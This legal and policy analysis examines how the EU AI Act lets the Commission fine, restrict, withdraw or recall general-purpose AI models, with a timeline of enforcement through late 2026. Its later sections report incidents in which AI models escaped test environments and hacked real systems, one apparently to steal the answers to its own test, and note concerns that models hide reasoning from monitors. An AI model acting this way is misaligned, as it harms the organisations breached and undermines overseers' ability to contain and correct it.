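Article 93 uses the word "request" throughout, which sounds like something a company may refuse. By contrast, national authorities can "order" a withdrawal or recall under the EU's ordinary product rules. If the company takes no corrective action, the authorities must ensure that the product comes off the market.

The AI Act has a similar procedure for AI systems that break its rules. As Perez explains, the national authority gives the company at most 15 working days to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. If the company does none of these, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Article 93 has no equivalent second step for general-purpose models.

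*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes compulsion, which is within the Commission's power, from coercion, which is not. Coercive measures on a member state's territory need the cooperation of national authorities, so the Commission cannot send officials to switch off a provider's servers.

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. A request is therefore closer to an order than its name suggests. The Act also refers to "requesting" access to a model for an evaluation, and the Commission's implementing regulation treats such a request as a formal decision. It would be natural to treat a request for withdrawal the same way, although the regulation does not do so expressly.

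The requirement of intent or negligence partly protects a provider that tries to comply but cannot. For instance, if the Commission requested the recall of an open-weight model, the provider could remove the download, warn users and argue that it was not at fault for the copies it could not reach.

### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine is again 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

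If a company with a turnover of €80 billion ignores a request to withdraw its model, the Commission can fine it at most 3% of that turnover, or €2.4 billion. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover (€1.2 million). The maximum fine would be 37.5% of its annual revenue and could easily bankrupt it. Article 99, which governs fines for breaches involving AI systems, limits small companies to the lower of the two figures, but Article 101 has no such rule.

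The Commission does not have to impose the maximum fine. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. The fine must be proportionate as well as dissuasive, so €15 million would be difficult to justify if the start-up had acted only a few days late.

For the large company, the fine may be too small to deter it. If the model brings in €30 million a day in Europe, the maximum fine equals 80 days of that revenue. A company that expected the Commission to take a year to impose the fine could make more money by ignoring the request than by complying. Few companies would reason this way, because they would also risk losing their reputation and their customers' trust, and facing lawsuits from anyone the model harmed. But the incentive to ignore the request is strongest for the models that earn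 the most.

A penalty that grows each day would remove much of this incentive. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk points out that neither the Act nor the draft implementing regulation sets the grounds, procedure or maximum amounts for them. The EU's laws on online platforms and large digital gatekeepers expressly set all three. The final regulation mentions the payments but does not set these rules either, so the Commission would take a considerable legal risk if it tried to impose one. It could instead make a new request and fine the company again if it ignored that too, but the Act does not specify whether the Commission may repeat fines this way.

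### Binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk during the dialogue, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can resolve an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

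In the example, the company might offer to limit cybersecurity work to vetted customers within three days. It might also promise to repeat the network test every month with the best publicly available tools, and to tell the AI Office if the success rate rose above 70%. The Commission would get a quick restriction and bind the company to keep reassessing the model, on terms designed by the people who know the model best. The company would avoid a request for withdrawal and perhaps a fine.

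A vague commitment, such as one to "maintain appropriate cyber safeguards", would give the Commission little to enforce, and by accepting it the Commission would have declared the matter closed. The provider has no right to this procedure, because the AI Office can choose not to hold a dialogue and the Commission can refuse the provider's commitments.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine the company for breaking its commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", but the company offered this measure itself. In competition cases, the Commission has an express power to fine a company for breaching a binding commitment. Under the AI Act, it could argue that making a commitment binding turns it into a requested measure. Alternatively, it could request the same measure under Article 93(1) and fine the company if it still refused, which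 would be legally safer but slower.

### Reopening a closed case

The implementing regulation also sets rules for proceedings that may end in a fine. If the Commission finds no grounds for one, it must close the proceedings by decision. Under Article 6(2), it can reopen them, including in these situations:

- The measures it requested are ineffective.
- The provider has not respected its binding commitments.
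- The Commission closed the case on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
- The systemic risks that the model poses at EU level have changed significantly.

Suppose the Commission accepts the company's commitments and closes the case in January 2027. In June, a better tool raises the model's success rate from 60% to 90% and lets it successfully attack networks where it had previously failed. The Commission could reopen the case because the risk had changed, even if the company had kept all its commitments and not altered the model.

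The question is harder if the tool is old and the evaluators failed to try it. The company could argue that the model could always do this, so the Commission's knowledge has changed but the risk has not. The Commission could answer that it closed the case on incomplete information. It would probably succeed, because the word "including" shows that the list is not exhaustive.

The draft regulation allowed the Commission to reopen cases "at any time", according to PPC Land. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected that this power would leave companies in permanent uncertainty, and asked that reopening require significant new evidence relevant to the original case. The final regulation drops the words "at any time" but adds no deadline and no general requirement of new evidence. Companies therefore still can't be sure that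 a closed case will stay closed, though a model may also turn out to be less safe than it seemed when the Commission closed the case.

Article 6(2) concerns proceedings for a fine. The Commission does not need to reopen them to make a new request under Article 93, because Article 5(2) allows it to use its other powers before any such proceedings begin. If the Commission has accepted binding commitments, the company might cite the declaration that there were no further grounds for action. The best reply is that the declaration could only cover the facts at the time.

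### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation appears to give the Commission a faster way to take a model off the market. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, including preventing the provider from making a model available. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on a first examination.

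The order could stop a new model's launch. It should also be able to stop the supply of a model already in use, because under the Act every commercial supply of a model counts as making it available, and the list of possible measures is open-ended. Uuk asked the Commission to confirm this in the text and to let the power continue after proceedings open, since a long investigation might reveal an urgent danger partway through. The Commission made neither change.

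Interim measures require an infringement, so they are less useful against a provider that has followed the rules. In the example, the company restricted nothing after learning of the 60% success rate, so the Commission could point to an apparent breach of the company's duty to reduce systemic risk. A breach would be harder to show if the danger had been discovered that morning and the company was already working on it. The Commission could still request restriction or withdrawal under Article 93, which does not require an infringement.

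It is also seriously questionable whether the Commission could give itself this power. The Act does not mention interim measures against general-purpose models. The Commission created them in an implementing act, a type of regulation it adopts to carry out a law made by the European Parliament and the Council. A Verfassungsblog (2025) article on the Code of Practice cites the Court of Justice's rule that implementing acts "may neither amend nor supplement" the law, even on minor points.

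The regulation relies on two provisions of the AI Act. Article 92(6), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to set out detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations. Article 101(6) requires it to set out "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that keeps a model off the market is not an evaluation, and it is not obviously a safeguard for the company that receives it. The regulation's recitals do not explain where the power to issue such an order comes from.

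CCIA Europe argued in April 2026 that the power went beyond the Act and asked the Commission to delete it. Uuk argued the opposite, citing the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act against a serious risk before the science is certain. That principle can justify using an existing power, but it is much less clear that it can create one. Both wrote about the draft, and no court seems to have ruled on the final text, so the legal arguments depend largely on how one reads the Act.

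The Commission's best argument is that Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to request a model's withdrawal without opening proceedings, and that Article 5(3) only describes how to do so in an emergency, under stricter conditions. It could also cite the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases because it needed them to do its job effectively, even though the regulation then in force did not mention them.

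However, Article 93 provides for requests, while Article 5(3) provides for orders, and its measures are not limited to those in Article 93. Neither of the provisions on which the regulation relies mentions Article 93. The EU legislature has also included express powers to order interim measures in newer laws, such as the Digital Services Act for online platforms, but not for models in the AI Act. On balance, the challenge looks stronger than the defence, at least if the Commission used Article 5(3) for something that Article 93 would not allow.

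Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. To fine a company for refusing, the Commission would have to connect the refusal to some other breach. In an emergency, it would therefore be in a stronger legal position if it requested withdrawal under Article 93(1)(c) and gave the company little or no time to respond. That request has a clear basis in the Act and does not require an infringement, and the company can be fined for refusing it.

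### How a provider can defend itself

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the ordinary product regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate the measure to the provider without delay, and explain how and by when the provider can challenge it. Before taking a measure, it must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act at once, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

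CCIA Europe complained that Article 5(3) contained no right to be heard before an interim measure. The final text still contains none, but Article 94 applies anyway and an implementing act cannot override it, which weakens the objection.

A provider has more extensive rights before the Commission imposes a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the provider did wrong, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The provider can request an extension if it gives good reasons before the deadline. Its reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence.

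BSA criticised the lack of an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both standard in competition cases. The final regulation adds neither. The lack of an oral hearing could matter in a dispute over whether a test drew out a model's real abilities. At a hearing, an engineer could quickly explain why a scaffold was unrealistic and answer any questions officials had, which may be harder in writing.

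Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted documents, and they are not allowed to share the contents with the provider. The provider has no right to the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. It may therefore never see the panel's discussion of an alert that started the case, although the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

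The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten unless a court case suspends the period. If a company gave the Commission misleading test results on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission sent a further request for information in March 2031, the deadline would move to March 2036, and no later step could extend it beyond 1 March 2037. These limits apply only to fines, so they do not prevent the Commission from requesting a model's withdrawal, however old the model or its provider's mistakes are.

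A provider can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A provider should also be able to challenge a request for withdrawal, because ignoring the request can lead to a fine. The court could annul an unlawful request but could not replace it with a milder measure. Providers generally have two months to bring such a case. A provider challenging an interim measure could also argue that Article 5(3) is invalid. Bringing a case does not suspend the Commission's decision, so the provider would normally have to keep the model off the market until judgment unless it persuaded the court to suspend the decision.

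## What an order can change once a model is in use

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the AI Act doesn't specify what either involves. Article 3 defines both terms only for AI systems. The July 2026 amendment added definitions of small and mid-sized companies to Article 3, but did not define withdrawal or recall for models.

Withdrawal of an AI system means any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies after the provider has supplied a system to deployers, the people or organisations that use it for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. It means any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

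### What a recall of a model could mean

The obvious solution is to read the same definitions with "model" in place of "AI system". The European Commission (2025) has done this for "serious incident", which Article 3 also defines only for systems. Its guidelines apply the same list of harms to incidents involving general-purpose models.

On this reading, a measure can count as a recall even if some copies survive, because it only has to aim at getting the model back or disabling it. The provider of an open-weight model could not refuse a recall by arguing that complete success was impossible. It would have to do what it could, such as removing the download and asking known users to delete their copies.

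The word "deployers" fits models less well, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home as a hobby is not a deployer. A strict reading would therefore leave that copy outside the recall. A court could adopt that reading, or it could prefer the definition of recall in the EU's ordinary product rules, which refers to end users and would include the hobbyist.

Restriction raises fewer problems. Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text, refers to restricting "the making available on the market", a phrase that Article 3 defines for models. The definition covers only supply on the EU market, so a provider could comply with a restriction and still serve customers in Brazil.

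The Commission could avoid most arguments about definitions by listing the actions it wants and the date for each. It should also name the versions its request covers. Because the Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, a request to withdraw "the model" might also block a repaired version.

### Who has to act, and what survives

The effect of a request depends largely on who holds the weights.

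| How people get the model | Who has to act | What stops in the EU | What survives | How users might get round an EU-only limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its developer's servers | The developer | All use of the model | Text and code that users have saved | Connect through another country |
| Through other companies' clouds | The developer and each cloud company | Use through those clouds | Copies on customers' own servers, until they delete them | Use a cloud account held abroad |
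| Inside other companies' products | The developer, then each product's maker | Features that need the model | Products that can switch to another model | Use a foreign version of the product |
| As downloaded weights | The developer, then everyone with a copy | The official download and updates | Existing copies and anything people build from them | Download a copy posted elsewhere |

A developer that runs its own service must work out which users are in the EU. It can check internet addresses, but users can get around that check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Checks on payment details or identity are harder to evade but more intrusive. The developer can avoid the problem by switching the model off everywhere, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

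Cloud companies also sell access to models that other companies developed. Article 93 requests go to the model's provider, and a cloud company that only hosts the model is usually not its provider. The Act calls a company that passes on another company's AI system a "distributor", but has no equivalent term for one that passes on a model. The Commission would therefore depend on the developer's contract with the cloud company, which ought to let the developer end the service at short notice.

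Some developers also copy a model onto a customer's own computers. Withdrawal would prevent new copies, while recall would require existing customers to delete theirs. The developer knows who these customers are and can enforce its contracts with them, so a recall could work fairly well.

A firm that built a coding assistant on a withdrawn model can switch to another model, but has to test the product again. Under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most products whose developer also makes the underlying model. It can have these products withdrawn or recalled under the rules for AI systems, instead of acting against the model, but must first notify the national authority concerned. If a fault lay in ChatGPT's filters, for example, the AI Office could act against ChatGPT and leave the model available to other companies.

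National authorities supervise most products that other companies build on a model. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

A product maker that keeps using a withdrawn model may be treated as the model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company counts as the provider. This guidance covers models first supplied outside the EU, but the Commission could apply the same reasoning to a model that its developer has since withdrawn. The product maker would then have the provider's duties and could itself receive an Article 93 request.

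### Why open weights defeat a full recall

Because a provider cannot retrieve published weights, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for thorough testing before release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that it is hard to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, because users can disable identifying marks and keep no logs. An authority would therefore struggle to measure how well a recall had worked.

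People also modify the models they download. If a company's changes are large enough to make it the provider of a new model, a request to the original developer would not bind that company, so the Commission would have to send it a separate request. The original developer has no more control over copies with smaller changes than over other downloaded copies.

It still helps if the developer deletes its own download page and asks hosting sites to remove reposted copies. Article 93 does not bind those sites, because the European Commission treats the developer that uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores the file, but many sites might cooperate anyway. Cloud services matter even more for large models, since few people own the hardware to run them. If a cloud company stopped offering such a model, many of its users could still legally download the model but would have no practical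 way to run it.

The developer also controls later versions. Measure 5.1 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives staged access, including keeping the weights private at first, as an example of a safeguard. A developer could offer the next version as a hosted service for six months, watch how people use it and then decide whether to publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code stresses safeguards before release because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

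An order can also influence commercial users. A bank that learns of a recall will probably stop using the model because it has regulators, insurers and customers to consider, but a criminal gang will keep using it. These measures are therefore better at preventing accidents and careless use than at stopping the people most likely to attack someone.

The value of an order also depends on what else is available. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that policymakers should judge open release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond that from closed models and existing technology. Removing a model achieves little if five equally capable ones can already be downloaded, but it could achieve much more if the model is the first with a dangerous ability and is removed before many people have copied it.

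### How far the open-source exemptions go

The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules, but not from the duties concerning systemic risk. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider need not prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on its model if it publishes the model under a free and open-source licence and makes public the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under another exemption, such providers outside the EU need not appoint an EU representative. Providers that qualify for either exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

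Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of these models must meet all the obligations, even if the models are open-source.

Article 93 contains no open-source exemption, so the Commission can request the withdrawal of any general-purpose model. But it may struggle to enforce a request against a small foreign developer with no representative in the EU.

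The exemptions can also make a later recall harder. To qualify, a provider must let everyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use. So it gives up much of the legal control it would need to demand copies back. But the Commission allows specific licence terms that prohibit uses posing a significant risk to public safety. Such a term could help against a company that ignored a warning, though it would not deter anyone willing to break the law.

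### Removals under data-protection law

Governments have forced or persuaded AI companies to take chatbots off national markets, mostly over privacy. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after giving users more information and control over their data. During the block, OpenAI refunded its paying Italian customers and stopped renewing their subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*.

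The block disrupted some people's work, but many found a way around it. The 2023 version of a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian software developers' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly. Output may therefore have recovered partly because the block was easy to evade.

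The revised study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found a more mixed effect. It compared the daily work of more than 36,000 users of the coding site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced users there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few companies had built their operations around it. Removing a model that now runs a company's customer service could do much more damage, although the company would also have more alternatives.

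The Garante acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, again to protect Italian users' data. According to the Garante (2025), the two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered them to limit their processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes the order as immediate and definitive, though it was to last only until the companies fixed the problems.

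An order is much harder to enforce against a company that denies the authority has any power over it. The DeepSeek app was unavailable in Italian app stores, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that the web version still worked, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. OpenAI, by contrast, had negotiated its return to Italy within a month.

DeepSeek paused downloads of its apps in South Korea while it worked with the country's privacy regulator. The apps disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of 15 February 2025 (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025), but the website remained accessible (Nover, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*). Because removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones, this was a withdrawal and not a recall.

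Downloads resumed on 28 April. Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that the regulator found DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched there. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations. The suspension seems to have given the regulator bargaining power, even though it did not apply to the website.

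These cases show that an authority can restrict a chatbot quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it can restrict a dangerous model. A European firm can run DeepSeek's downloadable model on its own servers without sending its users' data to DeepSeek. This removes the Garante's main concern, but the copy would keep any dangerous ability the model had.

### Sudden shutdown or staged restriction

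Before the AI Act became law, researchers had proposed responses less drastic than shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a four-stage process: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the measures a company could take: restricting certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, prohibiting particular uses or shutting the model down. The company can combine these measures, but it needs continuous monitoring and should decide in advance what would trigger each one.

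In the earlier example of a hosted model and a free hacking tool, the developer could stop the model from running programs for customers it had not vetted, or limit how much those customers could use it. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack took models at least 30 million tokens, so a cap of 5 million tokens a day per account would stretch such an attack over at least six days. An attacker could avoid that delay by opening six accounts, so the cap would mainly give the developer more time to notice.

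A staged restriction does much less harm than a shutdown if the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose the model has 100,000 business customers, of whom 2,000 use it for security work. Vetting would delay only the security users, while a shutdown would interrupt every customer, perhaps including a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages. An authority can therefore reasonably restrict a model on weaker evidence than it would need to shut it down, and tighten the restriction as test results arrive.

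A shutdown is the better choice when such restrictions keep failing. It may also be necessary if the model starts attacking other computers during ordinary tasks, because vetting customers would not prevent that. The developer can reduce the disruption by moving customers to an older model without the fault. Product makers can prepare by testing a second supplier's model.

Companies have reasons to delay either response, and O'Brien and colleagues include harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles. A developer that restricts its model alone may lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same weakness, and the danger would move with them. An authority can reduce this problem by testing both models and, if necessary, restricting both.

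Advance notice gives users of a hosted model time to finish urgent work and arrange a replacement. With an open-weight model, notice would probably cause a rush of downloads. The developer should therefore remove the files before announcing the withdrawal, and the Commission would have good reason to use the urgent procedure instead of giving the developer the usual 10 working days to respond.

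## How the EU has used its powers since August 2026

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions to AI companies and was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not announced any evaluation, fine or request to restrict a model.

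### The incidents of July 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the live systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to their own test. One of them was OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. In its report, OpenAI attributed the broadest role to a model it used only internally.

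Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The tests were supposed to keep the models away from real systems.

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public. The officials also said they would consider following up "more formally". Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, had complained about the Hugging Face incident: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because providers report incidents to the Commission, which does not have to tell Parliament.

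Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests. The incidents showed that the companies had failed to contain their models, which is different from a fault in a product on sale. But they also showed what the models could do to real targets. That evidence is relevant to reassessing a released version and can require an updated Model Report under the Code of Practice. The Hugging Face incident involved two of the Code's four listed risks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

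### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen said it wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. It also asked how they monitor the use of a model after release. This last question bears most directly on the duty to keep reassessing, because a company that does not monitor how people use its model is unlikely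 to notice that it has become more dangerous.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Other reports do not separate the two groups. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also gives a single total. If Euractiv's account is right, probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer the safety questions.

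Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The companies behind the July incidents may therefore have received formal questions later than companies with no known incident.

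The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a "simple" request, but it cannot fine one for ignoring the request unless it has first demanded the information by formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which a company risks a fine only after the Commission has repeated an unanswered request. Article 101 of the Act does not make this distinction, but a warning would make a first fine easier to defend.

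### September: talk of a recall

On 11 September, independent researchers revealed OpenAI's part in the RubyGems incident. The same day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models.

This only restates what Article 93 allows. Regnier did not threaten a particular model or set a deadline, and the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU. But Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier's claim that the Act was "fully enforced" was overstated, because its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply and providers of older models had until August 2027 to comply.

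By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. These tests are the closest the EU is known to have come to examining a leading model itself, but do not appear to be an evaluation under Article 92. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

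A company that offers access voluntarily can end it. If ENISA's tests are not an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission probably could not require a better safeguard based on them alone.

### October and November: more questions

The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October. The panel discussed models escaping control, whether developers can still monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

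According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Whether they are adequate depends partly on the unresolved dispute over tests.

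Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She did not name any companies, but Euronews reported that day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. So far the EU had only made formal requests for information and had not opened the proceedings that can lead to a fine.

The Commission wrote to the two companies again in November. According to a Rapporteur report summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The first question suggests that the Commission still lacked a complete list of incidents more than three months after the July disclosures. With the last, the Commission came close to asking whether the companies had reassessed their models, as the Act requires for any model it covers.

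The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought. If a model does more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, its developer may miss the signs that should prompt a reassessment.

### The position in early December

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

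The Commission is known to have used only one of its formal powers over general-purpose models, the power to request information. It has not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a measure under Article 93, an interim measure or a fine. An evaluation could have begun confidentially, but customers would almost certainly have noticed if the Commission had forced the withdrawal of a widely used model.

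Opening proceedings would not restrict either company's models, and it might even end the Commission's chance to order interim measures.

### How many people do this work

Press reports of how many people enforce these rules range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. In late July, The Next Web reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. That is probably the AI safety unit, and the lower figure may be due to vacancies or to who counts as staff.

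*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were new, the Office would have nearly 80 people for this work. But the number is so close to the other two figures that it may well describe the existing unit.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. The whole AI Office has 140 people, many of whom do other work, such as promoting innovation or supervising AI products. Its safety unit would need to be about four times its present size to reach 160 by itself. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than that suggests, since lawyers and other officials outside the unit also work on enforcement.

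With ten providers, which is within the range the Code's drafting chairs expected, a unit of 40 would have four people per provider, or one for each of the Code's four listed risks. The same people would also have to read incident reports, follow up complaints and prepare evaluations. ENISA and the scientific panel can help, but the AI Office still has to manage their work and judge the results.

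### The dispute over pace

Complaints about the AI Office's resources began before the enforcement powers took effect. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. In July, think tanks, MEPs and dozens of AI experts urged the Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arose. By October, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had joined the critics, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

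The most detailed demands came in an open letter to the European Council, which is made up of the member states' leaders. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with the support of two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, with the requests for information followed by evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and argued that these measures would benefit European companies.

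The letter's signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these, including what companies report about training compute and test results. This is their best argument, because providers estimate their own compute and test their own models, and it took outside researchers to reveal OpenAI's part in the RubyGems incident.

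Removing GPT-5.6 Sol from the EU market would be a less convincing response to the July incidents, because European customers would lose the model but OpenAI could keep testing it the same way elsewhere. Better containment would address the problem more directly, though the Commission would normally have to evaluate the model before requesting that measure.

The European Commission defends its preference for dialogue by pointing out that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and that the AI Office has received information from them and discussed their practices since 2025. Informal contact is practical for a small office, which can get an answer from an engineer in an afternoon but might spend months on a formal case. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public, and companies might be slower to do this if they expected every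 admission to lead to a fine.

The Commission also has a legal reason to be cautious. If it fined a company over an incident during testing, the company would probably argue in court that the Act did not apply. Losing an early case could put much of what happens inside AI companies beyond the AI Office's reach, so it makes sense for the Commission to establish first which models were involved and whether they were already on the market.

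But dialogue works only as well as the companies' answers. The AI Office had been in dialogue with companies for a year before August, yet it found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. Euronews reported formal requests to both companies about eleven weeks after officials first spoke of following up. That delay is easier to defend for a past incident than for a model that might do the same thing again. The case for at least one evaluation was strong once the voluntary answers had fallen short.

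If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it would be following roughly the same timetable as under the Digital Services Act. That Act's duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, as Christoph notes.

That timetable may be too slow for AI models. OpenAI's flagship in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 10 September ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra. After a two-year investigation, the Commission might fine a company over a model that hardly anyone still uses. Such a fine could deter other companies, but it would not help the people exposed to the model during the investigation.

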